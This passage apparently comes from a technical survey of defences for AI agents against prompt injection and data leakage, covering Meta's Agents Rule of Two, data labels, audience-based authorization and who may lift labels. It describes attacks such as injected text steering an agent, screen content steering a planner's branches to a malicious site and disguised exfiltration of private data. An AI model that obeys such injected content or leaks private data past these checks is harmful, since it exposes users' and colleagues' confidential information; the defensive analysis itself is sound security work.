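A developer can avoid most of this machinery by keeping the dangerous combination from arising. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these:

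- untrusted input;
- access to sensitive systems or private data;
- the ability to change something or communicate with the outside.

A person or some other reliable check must supervise any agent that needs all three at once. The last item is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file as well as sending data.

Meta gives three ways to make an email assistant comply. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through, such as by researching something on the web and then opening internal systems, but it must permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens them.

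Labels can enforce much the same rule with fewer restrictions. In Microsoft's GitHub example, the agent has all three kinds of access from the start. The policy blocks a public post only if the session already contains both untrusted and private content, so it doesn't interrupt work that involves only public repositories.

Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, objects that having people approve messages shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". The studies of approval prompts in the previous section largely support this. Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't fit well with some of the uses people most want, such as an agent working in the background.

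According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a diagram accompanying the rule labelled every pair of properties "Safe", but "safer" would have been more accurate. An agent that reads strangers' text and can send messages may still send spam, even if it has no private data to leak. Meta's own list of limitations includes spam, mistakes by the agent and users who approve things blindly.

The rule also applies only within a single session, but many agents save notes for later ones. If one session stores a stranger's text and the next reads it alongside private files, each session could look compliant while the two together have all three properties. Developers would have to treat saved notes as untrusted input.

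### When the wrong reader is a colleague

Sometimes an agent leaks data to a colleague in the same chat. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells a scenario in which a chief financial officer (CFO) adds an agent to a Slack channel, using their own credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent retrieves budget spreadsheets, compensation plans and executive salary schedules, all of which the CFO may see, and posts an answer that includes the chief executive's salary.

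This version is Hardy's problem, and running the agent with the analyst's permissions would fix it. But if the CFO asks the same question in the same channel, checking the requester's permissions can't catch the leak, because the CFO and the agent are both allowed to see the salaries but the rest of the channel is not.

Kolhe proposes checking the audience before the agent fetches anything. The system would work out which data every member of the channel may see and issue a credential limited to that data, so the salaries would never reach the model. FIDES uses lists of readers to make a similar check later, when the agent tries to send something. Checking early leaves less room for error, but checking later lets the agent use private data in steps whose results stay private.

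Microsoft's sample policy for posting to Teams, its workplace chat service, compares the channel's members with the content's permitted readers and checks with the user if any member isn't on the list. It skips the comparison when nothing untrusted has influenced the request, on the assumption that the user must have intended the disclosure. The policy therefore stops a stranger from causing a disclosure but doesn't catch an agent that misjudges its audience. For example, an answer to the CFO's own question, drawn from trusted company files, would be posted without the comparison.

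Kolhe, who works at Okta, a seller of access-management software, stretches the idea to cover four serious flaws from 2025. In one of them, at ServiceNow, an attacker could impersonate any user by knowing their email address. A check on recipients would not have stopped this, because the impersonated user was entitled to everything. The proposal also has practical limits. The members of a large channel may have very little access in common, and someone who joins next month may be able to read what the agent posted today.

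### Where labels get lost

Software can pass on a label only while it can follow the data, and it loses track when a phone agent retypes a number from a screenshot. The system could give everything the agent types the labels of everything the agent has seen on screen, but it would need to know what was on the screen and whose it was. Current phones don't provide that information.

Agents that operate screens also fit badly with the Dual LLM pattern, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have a trusted model write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects, so instructions on the screen can't add new actions. But an attacker can make the screen look like one of those situations, so that the agent takes the branch the attacker wants, for instance to a malicious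 website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and say it needs further defences.

A summary inherits its sources' labels however the model phrases it, so rewording is less of a problem for labels than for filters that search for particular text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses this in FLOWSEAL (2026), a system that keeps a list of every private record the agent may have used. Before a message goes out, a checker receives it along with those records, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references that a filter that receives only the message would miss. The checker is itself a model following a prompt, so its verdicts are less certain than those of a fixed rule.

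### When everything becomes private

Passing on labels so cautiously can block harmless sharing. If an agent summarizes twenty emails, each between the user and a different person, the only reader they have in common is the user. The summary can't go to anyone else, even if it contains only meeting times. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being informative.

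The supplier negotiation from an earlier section is a hard case for these rules. The agent knows the highest price the user would pay, and only the user may read that figure. Every offer the agent writes depends on it and so inherits the restriction. Strict labels would keep the limit from the supplier, but only by blocking the offers, which would make negotiation impossible. If someone lifts the restriction so that the agent can send offers, the agent can also reveal the limit in them. DelegateGuard had the same problem in code review.

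Researchers are trying to make labels more precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling parts of the model's input separately and estimating how much each output reveals about each source. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive values in a tool call. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the messages that shaped a response, then has the model regenerate the response from those alone. This approach seems the soundest, because the discarded messages can no longer affect the wording. Estimates of influence can be wrong, and an attacker would look for those errors.

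Labels can also replace a blanket ban on tool use. The Dual LLM pattern denies every tool to a model that has read untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets such a model keep using tools, because the labels it has picked up restrict which calls it can make.

### Who may lift a label?

Someone must be able to remove a label that restricts where private data can go, or an agent could never send that data to anyone new. The model can't be allowed to remove it, because an attacker who steered the model could then remove the label.

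The user is the obvious person to decide whether a flagged data flow should go ahead, and label-based systems can ask them a more informative question than most. Microsoft suggests showing where the untrusted data came from, or who would see the private data for the first time. Prompt Flow Integrity also lets users trust a source once, always or never. A busy user may be tempted to choose "always", but then an attacker who later gets text into that source faces no check.

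The user may not be the right person to approve sharing data, either. Under Microsoft's scheme, Alex could approve sending Priya's sales figures to Marco, although Marco isn't authorized to see them. Alex could also forward Priya's email by hand, so the agent gives Alex no new power. To enforce its restriction, a company would have to stop users from removing some labels and deal with the complaints when a label is wrong.

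A policy can also remove labels automatically when little information passes, as FIDES does with yes-or-no answers. A yes-or-no answer is too short to leak a contract or deliver an instruction, but the attacker may still control which answer comes back. A fake meeting request produces a "yes", and the agent adds an event to the calendar, which is a nuisance. If the question were whether an invoice is genuine, a false "yes" could release a payment.
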